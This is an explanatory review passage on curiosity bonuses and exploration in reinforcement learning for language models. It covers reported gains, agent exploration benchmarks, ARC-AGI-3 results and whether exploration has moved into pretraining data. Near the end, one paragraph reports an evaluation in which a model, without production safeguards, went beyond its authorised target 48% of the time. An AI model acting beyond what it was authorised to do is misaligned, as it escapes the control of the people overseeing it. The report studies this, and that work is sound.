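With this safeguard, no attempt receives a bonus in a group where every attempt fails, and the model still learns nothing from that group. The bonus can only favour some correct answers over others, so it does not solve the problem that bonuses were invented for in games like Montezuma's Revenge.

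Gao and colleagues do the opposite and give the bonus only to wrong answers, to concentrate exploration on problems that the model still gets wrong. The bonus adds between 0 and 0.5 to a wrong answer's advantage, depending on its novelty, and the scale shrinks during training. In a group of five with one correct answer, the correct one has an advantage of +2 and each failure −0.5. The bonus can raise the most novel failure to 0, so training neither discourages nor encourages it. If all five fail, every advantage starts at 0 (ignoring a small reward for correct formatting), and the bonus makes the novel failures more likely. This pushes the model away from what it has been trying, but not specifically towards the right answer.

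Gao and colleagues add the bonus after the trainer has computed the advantages. The order matters because comparing answers within a group can magnify a tiny difference in novelty until it counts as much as the difference between right and wrong. For example, plain GRPO would ignore a group of four correct answers because their rewards tie. If one of them received a bonus of 0.01 before the comparison, its advantage would be +1.73 and each of the others would get −0.58, so the update would make three correct answers less likely.

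Other designs limit the bonus with a cap. Dai and colleagues train on

reward + ω × min(|reward| / κ, α × surprise)

where κ sets the largest bonus as a fraction of the reward, α scales the surprise and ω falls over time. Zhang and colleagues cap the advantage after adding the bonus, at a fixed percentage above its original value. An advantage of zero therefore stays at zero.

| Bonus | Attempts that receive it | Where it enters | Effect when every attempt fails |
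|---|---|---|---|
| IMAGINE | Wrong ones | Advantage | Novel failures become more likely |
| CDE, surprise | All, up to a cap | Reward | None if a wrong answer scores 0 |
| MERCI | Those more novel than their group's average, up to a cap | Advantage | None |
| Tuyls and colleagues | All | Reward | Novel failures become more likely |
| Punjwani and Goldblum | Correct ones | Reward | None |

### What the bonuses gained

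The table shows accuracy with and without a bonus added directly to ordinary training. In the Countdown puzzle, the model must combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. In the Spider test, it must write queries for databases that were not in the training data.

| Bonus | Model and test | Baseline | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMAGINE | Qwen2.5-3B, Countdown with four numbers | 38.7% (GRPO) | 47.4% |
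| IMAGINE | The same | 46.9% (DAPO) | 49.2% |
| IMAGINE | Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 80.8% (GRPO) | 82.5% |
| CDE, surprise | Qwen3-4B-Base, four mathematics benchmarks | 48.2% (GRPO) | 50.6% |
| CDE, 16 critic heads | The same | 46.5% (PPO) | 48.6% |
| MERCI | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, six mathematics benchmarks | 40.5% (GRPO) | 42.2% |
| MERCI | The same | 42.2% (DAPO) | 44.9% |
| MERCI | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Spider | 74.7% (GRPO) | 78.0% |
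| Random network distillation (Punjwani and Goldblum) | Qwen3-1.7B, five mathematics benchmarks | 45.6% (DAPO) | 45.1% |

Most of the gains are about two or three points. The largest, on Countdown, is nearly nine points, but scores on that test varied by about five points between runs. DAPO without a bonus also did almost as well as GRPO with one. Ali Taïga and colleagues similarly found that a better learning algorithm removed much of the apparent need for a bonus in Atari games.

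Gao and colleagues also advertise a 22% improvement on the 2024 AIME, but this figure is relative. Accuracy rose from 30.0% to 36.7%, or two more problems out of 30. Both models solved no more problems with eight attempts than with one, so the bonus hadn't made repeated attempts more useful there.

Dai and colleagues found that a surprise bonus improved results only when they reduced or removed it during training. They tried four schedules for its weight. A constant weight averaged 48.2%, the same as the GRPO baseline. Gradual reductions gave 48.7% and 49.7%, and the best result, 50.6%, came from keeping the bonus strong early on and then removing it abruptly. They compared the schedules on the same benchmarks they used for the headline result, so some of the 2.4-point gain may be luck from picking the best of four. The bonus also preserved the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers,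 which Jin and colleagues saw shrink under ordinary GRPO.

MERCI's effect on pass@k is less clear than its effect on single attempts. When Zhang and colleagues added it to GRPO, pass@256 rose from 50.0% to 60.0% on the 2025 AIME and from 76.7% to 80.0% on the 2024 AIME, a total of four more problems. On the other four mathematics benchmarks, small gains and losses nearly cancelled out. On Spider, the untrained model solved 94.6% of the tasks within 16 attempts. GRPO lowered this to 82.9%, and adding MERCI raised it only to 85.6%.

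Tuyls and colleagues set out to improve pass@k. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the elliptical bonus and compared it with GRPO and with Unlikeliness, a method that gives more reward to correct answers the current model considers unlikely. On the 2024 AIME, their model solved as many problems in 80 attempts as the GRPO model did in 256. GRPO alone fell behind the starting model at large k, as in the experiments by Yue and colleagues. The bonus removed that deficit on all three benchmarks, with slight losses at small k. They report that their model matches GRPO's pass@256 with 3.2 to 13.4 times fewer attempts. The largest multiple comes from GSM8K, where pass rates are above 90% and the curve is so flat that a gain of a point or less can save many attempts.

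They tested the same measure without training. The model writes a large pool of answers, and a program picks a varied subset to check. With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, this cut the number of checks needed to find a correct answer by more than half on four of five tasks, and the gains were largest on hard questions. With the weakest models, the method did no better than random picks, or did worse. It also failed when a high temperature had filled the pool with incoherent answers. It doesn't save computing time, because the model still has to write the whole pool.

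Punjwani and Goldblum's experiment is the only one in the table where a bonus lowered accuracy. Accuracy dropped slightly on all three models they trained, and the average across three seeds also fell. This contradicts the other results less than it seems to, because Punjwani and Goldblum kept the weight of the bonus constant during the run and tested only random network distillation in this way. Dai and colleagues also saw no gain with a constant weight.

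The damage outside mathematics is more worrying. After training with the bonus, Punjwani and Goldblum's model did better than its starting point on mathematics but worse on tests of general knowledge, logic puzzles and instruction following. They call the drops modest and attribute them to the reward covering only a small part of what the model knows. A model could forget most of Wikipedia and still earn full marks on mathematics, so the reward would not correct the loss. Studies that report only mathematics scores can't detect this harm.

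### Exploring with one model and teaching another

Punjwani and Goldblum therefore split the work between two copies of the starting model, an explorer and a student, in a method they call Exploration-Distillation. One round has four stages:

1. The explorer trains for 200 updates with DAPO and the novelty bonus, paid only on correct answers.
2. A filter keeps only those of the explorer's answers that are correct, finish within the token limit and contain no repetitive loops. From these it takes the shortest answer to each problem, up to 500 in total.
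3. The student, a fresh copy of the starting model, learns to imitate these answers.
4. The student trains for 100 more updates with DAPO, rewarded only for correctness.

The explorer can become unreliable or forget things without harming the student, because only filtered text passes between them. The explorer is discarded afterwards. The novelty score comes from random network distillation, applied to the explorer's activations at three depths and averaged over the answer. Those activations change as the explorer trains, so some of the measured novelty may come from changes in the model rather than new content.

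The total of 300 updates, or 19,200 attempts, matches the DAPO baseline. The imitation stage comes on top but is small. They also gave another baseline four times as many updates. The table shows accuracy per attempt, followed by pass@64, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Ministral-3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 / 73.8 | 61.1 / 79.9 | 28.0 / 56.5 |
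| DAPO | 45.6 / 74.6 | 62.6 / 81.1 | 29.6 / 60.1 |
| DAPO with the bonus | 45.1 / 74.4 | 62.2 / 80.8 | 29.2 / 59.2 |
| DAPO, four times as long | 47.3 / 76.2 | 63.6 / 82.8 | 30.9 / 62.4 |
| Explorer and student, one round | 48.9 / 77.8 | 64.7 / 84.5 | 32.2 / 64.6 |
| Explorers and students, several rounds | 51.8 / 83.0 | 66.5 / 87.6 | 34.8 / 72.6 |

One round beat the longer DAPO run on every model, using a quarter as many attempts. On Qwen3-1.7B, more than half of the 3.3-point lead over ordinary DAPO came from the 2026 AIME, where accuracy rose from 37.7% to 46.3%. The gains on the other four benchmarks were between 1.4 and 2.7 points.

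Splitting the same total budget into several rounds worked better still. Each round's student is the starting point for the next round's explorers and student, each round uses new problems, and the weight of the bonus falls from 0.75 to 0.25. Running several explorers in parallel also helped, mainly because the student then had correct answers to learn from on more problems. The gains levelled off at about three explorers and four rounds.

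The bonus made the explorers' answers more varied. With the default weight of 0.5, the explorer based on Qwen3-1.7B gave 12.6 different final answers per 2024 AIME problem, compared with 8.5 for plain DAPO. With a weight of 2, it gave 23.6. Each problem has one correct answer, so nearly all of the additional answers were wrong. The student taught by that explorer gave only 7.9 different answers, fewer than the starting model.

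A better sign is the number of distinct solution strategies, which Punjwani and Goldblum estimated by having a trained classifier group the solutions. The ratio of strategies to attempts was 0.100 for the starting model, 0.096 after DAPO and 0.143 after several rounds of their method. The entropy of the final answers fell from 1.42 to 1.30. So the student used more strategies while its final answers varied less, and Yu and colleagues' analysis suggests that this kind of narrowing is harmless.

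### What produced the gain

Part of the benefit may be unrelated to novelty, because the procedure also has the student imitate short, correct, cleanly finished solutions before its own reinforcement learning begins. Other developers have used this step without a curiosity bonus. DeepSeek, for example, fine-tuned its base model on correct answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning, and then ran reinforcement learning again. The study's tables include no explorer trained without a bonus, so the bonus's share of the gain can't be determined from them.

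The reported comparisons give mixed results. Three novelty measures produced students with average accuracies of 48.9%, 48.1% (the elliptical bonus with the square root) and 47.4% (distance to the nearest earlier answers). All three beat ordinary DAPO at 45.6%, but the weakest was about the same as the longer DAPO run at 47.3%. A moderate bonus also produced better students than a very strong one, which suggests that what the explorer writes matters.

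Punjwani and Goldblum also removed parts of the procedure and measured accuracy on the 2024 AIME. Plain DAPO scored 50.05% and the full procedure 52.76%. The student scored 49.79% without the filter and 49.84% without the final reinforcement learning. Both scores are within five correct answers of plain DAPO's, out of 1,920 attempts (64 at each of 30 problems). Either omission appears to remove the entire gain, although this is a single small test. The filter's separate preference for short solutions added only half a percentage point when they used three explorers.

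### How comparable the studies are

| Study | Largest model trained | Baselines | Variation reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 7 billion parameters, mostly 3 billion | PPO, GRPO, DAPO | Five runs with their spread |
| Dai and colleagues | 4 billion | PPO, GRPO | Single figures in the main results |
| Zhang and colleagues | 8 billion | GRPO, DAPO | Single figures in the main results |
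| Tuyls and colleagues | 7 billion | GRPO, Unlikeliness | Standard errors |
| Punjwani and Goldblum | 4 billion | GRPO, a GRPO variant, DAPO, longer DAPO | Three seeds for the direct bonus, single figures in the main results |

The amount of training also differs between papers. Gao and colleagues ran 250 updates on Countdown and only 20 on GSM8K, and their bonus lengthened the Countdown runs by up to a fifth. MERCI requires a second copy of the language model. Only Punjwani and Goldblum include a baseline with much more training in their main comparison. Quadrupling the training of ordinary DAPO gained 1.7 points on Qwen3-1.7B, about as much as many bonuses gained in other papers. A bonus that slows training therefore has to beat the same baseline trained for an equal amount of time.

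Except for the search-agent experiment by Zhai and colleagues, all of these results come from the people who designed the method being tested. That is normal for new methods, but the Atari bonuses looked better in their inventors' papers than in the later comparison by Ali Taïga and colleagues. Zhai and colleagues found no benefit, though their bonus was weak and the run stopped early. Punjwani and Goldblum tried the elliptical bonus only inside their own procedure. Their finding that a direct bonus does harm supports their case for separating the two models, so it needs an independent check as much as the positive results do.

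None of these groups trained a model with more than 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how a bonus in training would affect larger models. A stronger model may need a bonus less because its ordinary samples already include good solutions. But it may also benefit more, since Tuyls and colleagues found that selecting varied answers helped strong models most.

The reason may be that most of these bonuses use the language model to measure novelty. Dai and colleagues use its probabilities, Zhang and colleagues use a copy of it, and two other papers (Tuyls and colleagues; Punjwani and Goldblum) use its activations. Only IMAGINE uses a network with no pretraining. If two different proofs have similar activations, the second earns only a small bonus. Rewording a proof can also earn a bonus, without adding any new idea, if it changes the activations. A bonus based on the model therefore depends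 on pretraining too, and a model with poor representations measures novelty poorly.

### Unnecessary or unhelpful?

Language models don't need a bonus to start learning on these tasks. In experiments by Dai and colleagues, GRPO alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score from 9.2% to 48.2%, and adding the surprise bonus raised it another 2.4 points. Better formatting probably explains some of the 39-point gain, but the gain is still many times larger than the effect of the bonus. In Montezuma's Revenge, by contrast, adding random network distillation to PPO more than tripled its score.

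There is hardly any evidence on whether a bonus can get a language model to learn when ordinary training fails. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on Countdown with three or four numbers, where GRPO left it at 0.3% accuracy. With the bonus it reached 1.1%, or about eight more puzzles out of 1,024. A curiosity bonus should matter most in this situation, and it barely helped. But this is one very small model, and the other studies mostly used models and problems on which plain RLVR already worked.

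In the other results, four groups with quite different measures of novelty report gains over ordinary training, and the elliptical bonus repaired a loss at large k that plain GRPO causes. However, the gains are small and sensitive to the schedule and the baseline, and a bonus added directly can harm abilities that the reward doesn't cover. Punjwani and Goldblum's largest gain in pass@64 over ordinary DAPO, from 60.1% to 72.6% on Ministral-3-3B, came from a procedure that never gave the final model a novelty reward. Training an explorer in the same way with the bonus set to zero would show how much of that gain comes from curiosity.

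## Where does a pretrained model's own exploration fall short?

Nearly all the language-model training described so far used problems that a model answers in a single response, most of them in mathematics. Such problems test exploration poorly, because the model gets no new information from its environment while it works. The question already contains the facts needed to solve it. The model can try several lines of reasoning, but it gets no outside feedback on which is right, since the result of the answer check goes only to the trainer.

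Other tasks depend on facts that no training text contains. Suppose a door opens with a random four-digit code, which is written on a note in the next room. A model that guesses has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, and 64 attempts raise that chance only to 0.6%. More pretraining doesn't improve those odds, but an agent that finds and reads the note can open the door on its first attempt. Pretraining can still teach a model to look around, and several groups have measured how much current models do this.

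### Exploring without a task

Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, put language models into three text-based environments, gave them no task, and asked them to find out as much as they could within 100 steps. ALFWorld simulates a household, ScienceWorld simulates school science experiments, and TextCraft has crafting recipes that the player must discover. For each environment they had a list of checkpoints, such as places to reach, objects to find and ways to use them, and scored each model by the share it reached.

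They also tested whether the findings were useful. Each model summarised what it had learned, and the same small model, Qwen3-4B, then attempted tasks in that environment with and without the summary. The table gives averages over the three environments:

| Model that explored | Checkpoints reached | Change in Qwen3-4B's task success, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after GRPO on tasks | 12.6% | −1.2 |
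| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after GRPO on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

The small open models reached less than a third of the checkpoints, and their summaries didn't help any model that used them. Claude Opus 4.5, a much larger model from Anthropic, reached most of the checkpoints, and its summaries raised Qwen3-4B's success rate from 23.4% to 32.0%. So not all language models explore this poorly, though the table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from size and how much from training.

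Ordinary training on tasks made the small models explore less, partly because they stopped earlier. Qwen2.5-7B explored for an average of 37 to 63 steps before training, depending on the environment, and 7 to 12 afterwards. A model that has learned to finish a task and stop may carry that habit into a test that has no task. Early stopping doesn't explain the whole drop, though, because in ALFWorld the trained Qwen3-4B took nearly twice as many steps as before and still reached slightly fewer checkpoints.

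An agent can also complete tasks without learning much about its surroundings. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Task2Quiz, a test built from 30 text-game environments. The agent works through tasks that lead it past the rooms and objects it can reach, then answers questions about them. GPT-5.1 completed 68.75% of the tasks but answered only 50.2% of the questions correctly. It did best on questions about where objects were (62.5%) and worst on questions about hidden properties (35.9%), such as whether a box is locked, which an agent learns only by trying to open it.

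Liu, Yuan and colleagues conclude that agents explore too little and that this limits them more than poor memory does. Their design supports this only indirectly. If an agent never gathered the evidence for a question, the quiz counts "cannot be answered" as the correct reply, so that the agent loses nothing for what it didn't see. The score therefore depends mostly on how well the agent used what it saw. Qwen3-32B completed the fewest tasks of the four models (34.4%, with its full history in view) but had the best quiz score (58.6%). The test does show that task success is a poor guide to what an agent knows.

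### Seeing the answer and passing it by

Exploring helps an agent only if it recognises what is useful. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this by planting complete solutions in three benchmarks. For Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Verified, a set of bugs in real software projects, they put the solution in a file called solution.sh in the agent's working directory. In AppWorld, where the agent handles everyday jobs such as email and calendars through simulated apps, they added a command whose help text stated that it "returns the complete solution to this task".

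The researchers recorded whether the solution appeared in the agent's view and whether the agent then did anything with it, such as reading or running the file. These are the results for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI:

| Benchmark | Saw the solution | Used it | Success without a planted solution | Success with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 81.2% | 37.1% | 44.5% | 55.9% |
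| SWE-Bench Verified | 98.2% | 17.4% | 45.9% | 46.9% |
| AppWorld | 97.5% | 0.5% | 40.5% | 43.1% |

Two other models, GLM-4.7 and a fine-tuned version of Cohere's Command A, gave similar results. On Terminal-Bench, the three models saw the solution in 79–81% of all runs and used it in 37–50% of all runs. When the agent saw the solution, gpt-oss-120b used it 46% of the time and the other two models about 63%. So the general claim that agents ignore most of the solutions they discover doesn't hold for those two models on Terminal-Bench. It clearly holds in AppWorld, where every model saw the command in over 90% of runs and none used it in more than 6.3%.

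Engländer and colleagues found no sign that the agents left solutions alone because they suspected a trap. They had a language model classify what each agent wrote after it saw a solution and didn't use it. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b never mentioned the file in half of these runs, mentioned it without planning to open it in another 45%, and said that it preferred its own approach in 4.9%. However, the judge could only classify what the agents wrote down. Developers train models not to cheat on tests, and a model might leave an answer file alone for that reason without saying so. Renaming the file README.md, a name that agents open routinely, left the rate at 37.5%, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it.

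The agents were able to use the solution. When prompted to find and run the file, gpt-oss-120b did so in 95% of runs, and its success rate rose to 81.7%. A milder hint also helped. When the agent discovered the file and was asked to consider whether anything it had observed might be relevant, it used the file in 53.3% of runs, up from 37.1% without the hint.

Several settings changed how often the agents followed up on what they saw:

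- Higher reasoning effort helped a lot. On Terminal-Bench, the share of runs in which gpt-oss-120b used the file after seeing it rose from 18% at low effort to 46% at high effort.
- An instruction to investigate every file raised use from 23% to 37% of runs. The same prompt also gave the best single-attempt score on the original benchmark, 44.5% against 40.0%, so the habit was useful where nobody had planted anything.
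- A dedicated file-editing tool made the agents more successful on SWE-Bench but less likely to use the solution. They apparently went straight to editing.
- Sampling temperature made almost no difference anywhere between 0 and 1.

The temperature result matters for RLVR because RLVR explores through random sampling. Raising the temperature made the text more varied but didn't make the agent more likely to follow up on an odd file. Ordinary sampling did sometimes produce this behaviour. In ten attempts at each task, gpt-oss-120b used the file at least once on 82.5% of Terminal-Bench tasks, so a training group would often contain an example to reinforce. In AppWorld it used the command at least once on only 5.3% of tasks, so training would usually have no example to reinforce.

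Fine-tuning on a narrow set of tasks made the agents' attempts less varied. On the unmodified AppWorld, a model fine-tuned on AppWorld tasks solved 43.8% on the first attempt, against 34.7% for a model trained on a broader mix of command-line tasks. Within ten attempts, the broader model was ahead, 64.3% to 62.0%. Yue and colleagues found a similar crossover, although the training here was supervised. Engländer and colleagues also tried three ways of fine-tuning a model to follow up on surprises, including one that removed files in the middle of a task and put them back, but none worked.

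### Reinforcement learning that stalls

When a model rarely explores, reinforcement learning has few successes to amplify. *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ScienceWorld, where the agent must turn on a red light bulb. The instructions tell it to focus on the bulb first and then build a circuit, but the bulb is in another room. The agent takes the instruction literally, tries to focus on a bulb that isn't there, and fails. It does the same in later attempts, so its score stops improving. As with the hard mathematics problems, GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail this way, though here the agent only needed to walk to another room.

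Their remedy, EMPO², adds a memory and a curiosity bonus to GRPO. After each attempt, the model writes itself a tip, for example that it visited the kitchen and the bathroom without finding a green wire, and it can retrieve up to ten relevant tips during later attempts. Part of the training reinforces successful attempts with the tips removed from the prompt, so that the final model doesn't need them. The curiosity bonus for each new state is 1/n, where n is the number of similar states in the model's record. This falls faster than the 1/√N of the oldest count-based bonuses, and a state too similar to earlier ones earns nothing.

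On 19 ScienceWorld tasks, scored from −100 to 100, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged −61.3 before training, 33.2 after GRPO and 75.9 after EMPO². GRPO did well on some tasks, such as finding an animal (72.4), but badly on others, such as powering an electrical component, where it scored 15.1 and EMPO² scored 94.3. The gap was much smaller on WebShop, a simulated online shop, where the success rate was 66.1% for GRPO and 76.9% for EMPO².

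These gains are much larger than the two or three points that curiosity bonuses usually added in mathematics, but the memory may account for most of them. The main ablations remove parts of the memory training. Liu, Kim and colleagues show that the bonus keeps policy entropy higher, but this doesn't measure how much it adds to the score. They also tested only one model.

Ye and colleagues rewarded exploration more directly. In one rollout out of six, the agent had no task, and its reward was

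reward = checkpoints reached / all checkpoints

In the other five it received the usual reward for completing a task. They compared this mixture with training on only one of the two rewards, and tested every model both on tasks directly and after a period of free exploration. The table shows average task success over the three environments:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, direct | Qwen2.5-7B, exploring first | Qwen3-4B, direct | Qwen3-4B, exploring first |
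|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9% | 24.2% | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Task reward only | 68.4% | 67.4% | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Checkpoint reward only | 39.0% | 43.1% | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Both | 70.9% | 73.1% | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Training with only the checkpoint reward doubled Qwen3-4B's success on tasks, even though the model was never rewarded for completing one. A period of exploration helped only the models that had learned to explore. It also takes extra steps, so the results with and without it don't reflect equal amounts of interaction. Even without that period, adding the checkpoint reward improved one model by 2.5 points and the other by 3.3.

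In failed attempts, models trained only on tasks repeated an action in 63.4% of cases, often an invalid one, and never recovered from an error. After mixed training, models repeated an action in 24.9% of cases and recovered from an error in 20.1%.

The checkpoint reward resembles a curiosity bonus because it rewards discovery whether or not the task succeeds. It also avoids a problem seen in the mathematics experiments, since it has no novelty measure that an agent could satisfy by writing nonsense. But someone who already knows the environment has to list what there is to discover. No such list would exist for an unfamiliar environment, so a model would have to transfer exploratory behavior learned in other environments. Ye and colleagues tested this transfer only on altered versions of ALFWorld, with moved objects and changed rules. The model trained on both checkpoint and task rewards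 lost less performance there than the one trained on task rewards alone.

### ARC-AGI-3

The best-known test of exploration in unfamiliar environments is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. The player gets no instructions and must find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Each new level adds to the rules, and the only feedback is whether the player has completed the level.

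In the first tests on the 2025 preview, frontier models scored 0% and people 100%. Among the entries that beat language models was a program that contains no neural network at all, which Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025) describe in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*. It works in three steps:

1. It divides each screen into single-coloured shapes and ranks them by how likely they are to be something a player can click.
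2. It builds a map in which every distinct screen is a point, and records which actions it has tried there and where each one led.
3. If the current screen has an untried action of high enough rank, it takes one at random. Otherwise it follows the shortest known route to a screen that has one. When no such screen is left, it moves on to lower-ranked actions.

This is the simplest form of count-based exploration, because the program only needs to check whether an action's count is zero. The method relies on the games being deterministic and fully visible.

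With 4,000 actions in each of the three private games, the program solved 10 levels, an agent that chose actions at random solved 6, and the best language-model entry, which used GPT-4.1 to write code that played the games, solved 5. The language-model entry's score comes from a single official run, so the one-level difference from random play means little, but it was clearly no better. In full eight-hour runs the program solved more, a median of 16 private levels, although a bug limited it to 12 in the official evaluation, where it came third.

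In January 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*, a technical report on the foundation's previous contest, concluded that frontier reasoning "remains fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage". The full ARC-AGI-3 came out in March. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best frontier model at release, with 0.50%, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper on the benchmark. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives lower scores for two later models, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. These percentages are not comparable with the preview's count of solved levels, because they also depend on how many actions a model takes compared with human players.

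Then the scores rose quickly. ARC Prize reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% on the Standard harness, in a run that cost $26,000. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. Astra scored 99.9% the same day on another harness, the Provider Adapter. As of early October 2026, no later result appears to have beaten these.

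The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that the Standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations so that it can reuse earlier work. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, reports a similar effect. Retaining the reasoning and condensing the history tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With these settings, it solved all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first.

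The apparent failure to explore was therefore partly a memory problem. An agent that forgets which buttons it has tried will try them again, even if it is willing to experiment. The graph-search program kept a complete record of its actions, which may explain much of its lead over the language-model entry.

Memory doesn't explain the whole rise, because Astra's 62.7% came from the harness with the more limited memory. Astra also chose its actions selectively. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that it used 51.7% fewer actions per level than people on average, presumably in the run that scored 99.9%. An agent can only succeed with so few actions if it infers the rules from a few observations and picks its experiments accordingly. In these games, a language model can now explore an unfamiliar environment. The same article reports ARC Prize's caution that closed,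 deterministic puzzles don't capture the open-ended complexity of the real world.

### How the newer models learned to explore

The public record doesn't explain the improvement. On its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits the model to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, which together make up nearly all of a language model's development. OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed whether Astra trained on games like those in ARC-AGI-3, or whether any of its training rewarded exploration for its own sake, for example with a curiosity bonus. Either could have produced the improvement, as could a larger share of interactive tasks with ordinary rewards for success. Training on similar games is a particular concern because *ARC Prize 2025* warned of new forms of benchmark contamination.

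It is also unclear whether the newest models would still ignore planted solutions. Engländer and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and versions of Command A, none of which was at the frontier by September 2026. Newer models do sometimes explore beyond their instructions. In an OpenAI evaluation that gives models a difficult or impossible task, GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while Astra did so 0% of the time. If training caused that difference, developers are now also teaching models where not to explore, and a low rate of following up on unexpected finds could reflect those limits as well as a lack of curiosity.

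## Has exploration disappeared, or moved into the pretraining data?

Every language model in these experiments was pretrained, including the ones that explore well. One explanation for their success without a curiosity bonus, the relocation claim, is that people did the exploring before training started. Mathematicians tried proofs that failed, programmers ran code that crashed, and some of them wrote down what finally worked. Pretraining on that text makes a model likely to produce the steps that people found by trial and error, and reinforcement learning starts from that model.

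The earlier example of ten correct moves in a row shows how much pretraining could explain. A random player manages that about once in a million tries. If pretraining has raised the chance of the right move to 80% at each step, the player completes the sequence 11% of the time, and a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success 84% of the time.

Yiding Jiang's *The Era of Exploration* (2025) states most directly that exploration has moved into the pretraining data. He describes pretraining as a huge upfront "exploration tax" and thinks that distillation lets a small model benefit from a larger model's pretraining. He credits an earlier paper, *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2022), which distinguishes fitting a model to data (optimisation) from collecting the data (exploration). On that definition, supervised learning has an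 exploration problem too, because someone has to decide what goes into the dataset.

However, the earlier paper doesn't say that pretraining explores. Jiang and colleagues write that large models trained on fixed datasets strive for "generality without exploration". A fixed dataset is always incomplete and slowly goes out of date, and they expect models trained on one to have matching blind spots. So if exploration means trying behaviour of unknown value, the people who wrote the text did the exploring and the model was trained on their results.

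The claim makes four predictions:

- Changing the pretraining data, with the same reinforcement learning afterwards, should change what the model learns to do.
- More pretraining should make each step of reinforcement learning more productive.
- Reinforcement learning should stall on problems for which the data contain nothing relevant.
- Where nobody has done the trials yet, someone still has to do them, so pressure to explore should reappear elsewhere in the system.

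### Changing the data

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained models from scratch on controlled mixtures of mathematical text. The mixtures included three sets of worked solutions, each with a recognisable format. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 contain solutions in code, and OpenMathInstruct2 has them in ordinary language. The researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning on GSM8K's school word problems. Within one pass over the problems, a model with 150 million parameters was writing almost everything in a single format.

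The pretraining mixture determined which answer format the model adopted during reinforcement learning, even when a change in the mixture barely showed in the model's initial answers. After four passes over OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model wrote 62% of its answers in that dataset's format and 28% in TinyGSM's, but reinforcement learning moved it to TinyGSM's, which was more accurate. After eight passes, the initial split was similar, but the model moved to OpenMathInstruct1's format and ended up less accurate.

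This supports the first prediction only weakly, since a format is much shallower than a way of solving a problem. The data alone also didn't determine the outcome, because a model with a billion parameters, pretrained on the same mixture, moved to ordinary language. GPT-3.5, Mixtral and Llama 3.1 wrote these solutions, so the relocation claim has to include trials by earlier models as well as by people.

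A stronger test concerns how models search. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two base models of the same size, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, identically with PPO on the Countdown puzzle. Both started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%.

The researchers traced the gap to four habits: checking a result, abandoning an approach that fails, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Qwen already showed all four more often before training began. The first two matter in Countdown because they let a model explore within a single attempt. Four numbers can be arranged in 24 orders, with 64 choices of operators and five ways to place the brackets, giving 7,680 expressions, many of them equivalent. If each guess has a 2% chance of hitting the target, an attempt that makes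 up to 30 guesses, checking each one, succeeds about 45% of the time.

Gandhi and colleagues then changed Llama's starting point in several ways:

- They fine-tuned it on Countdown solutions that showed these habits, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the same reinforcement learning, Llama now matched Qwen.
- They used only solutions that ended in a wrong answer. Llama did just as well.
- They used empty or placeholder reasoning, some of it as long as the real thing. Llama stayed at 30–35%.
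- They continued its pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web pages that showed the habits, after a larger model had rewritten them in a question-and-answer form. Llama again came close to Qwen. A control set of the same size, rewritten in the same way from pages without the habits, helped little.

The last comparison is the best evidence for the first prediction because the amount and form of the text were the same, though it covers only one puzzle and one small model. Gandhi and colleagues also found that checking and backtracking are rare even in mathematical web pages, which fits the idea that people mostly leave failed attempts out of what they publish.

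### More pretraining, better reinforcement learning

Chess models take little enough compute to train that researchers can vary both pretraining and post-training. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on games people played on the website Lichess. They then used supervised fine-tuning on lines of play sampled from a pretrained model, followed by reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 only if every move was correct.

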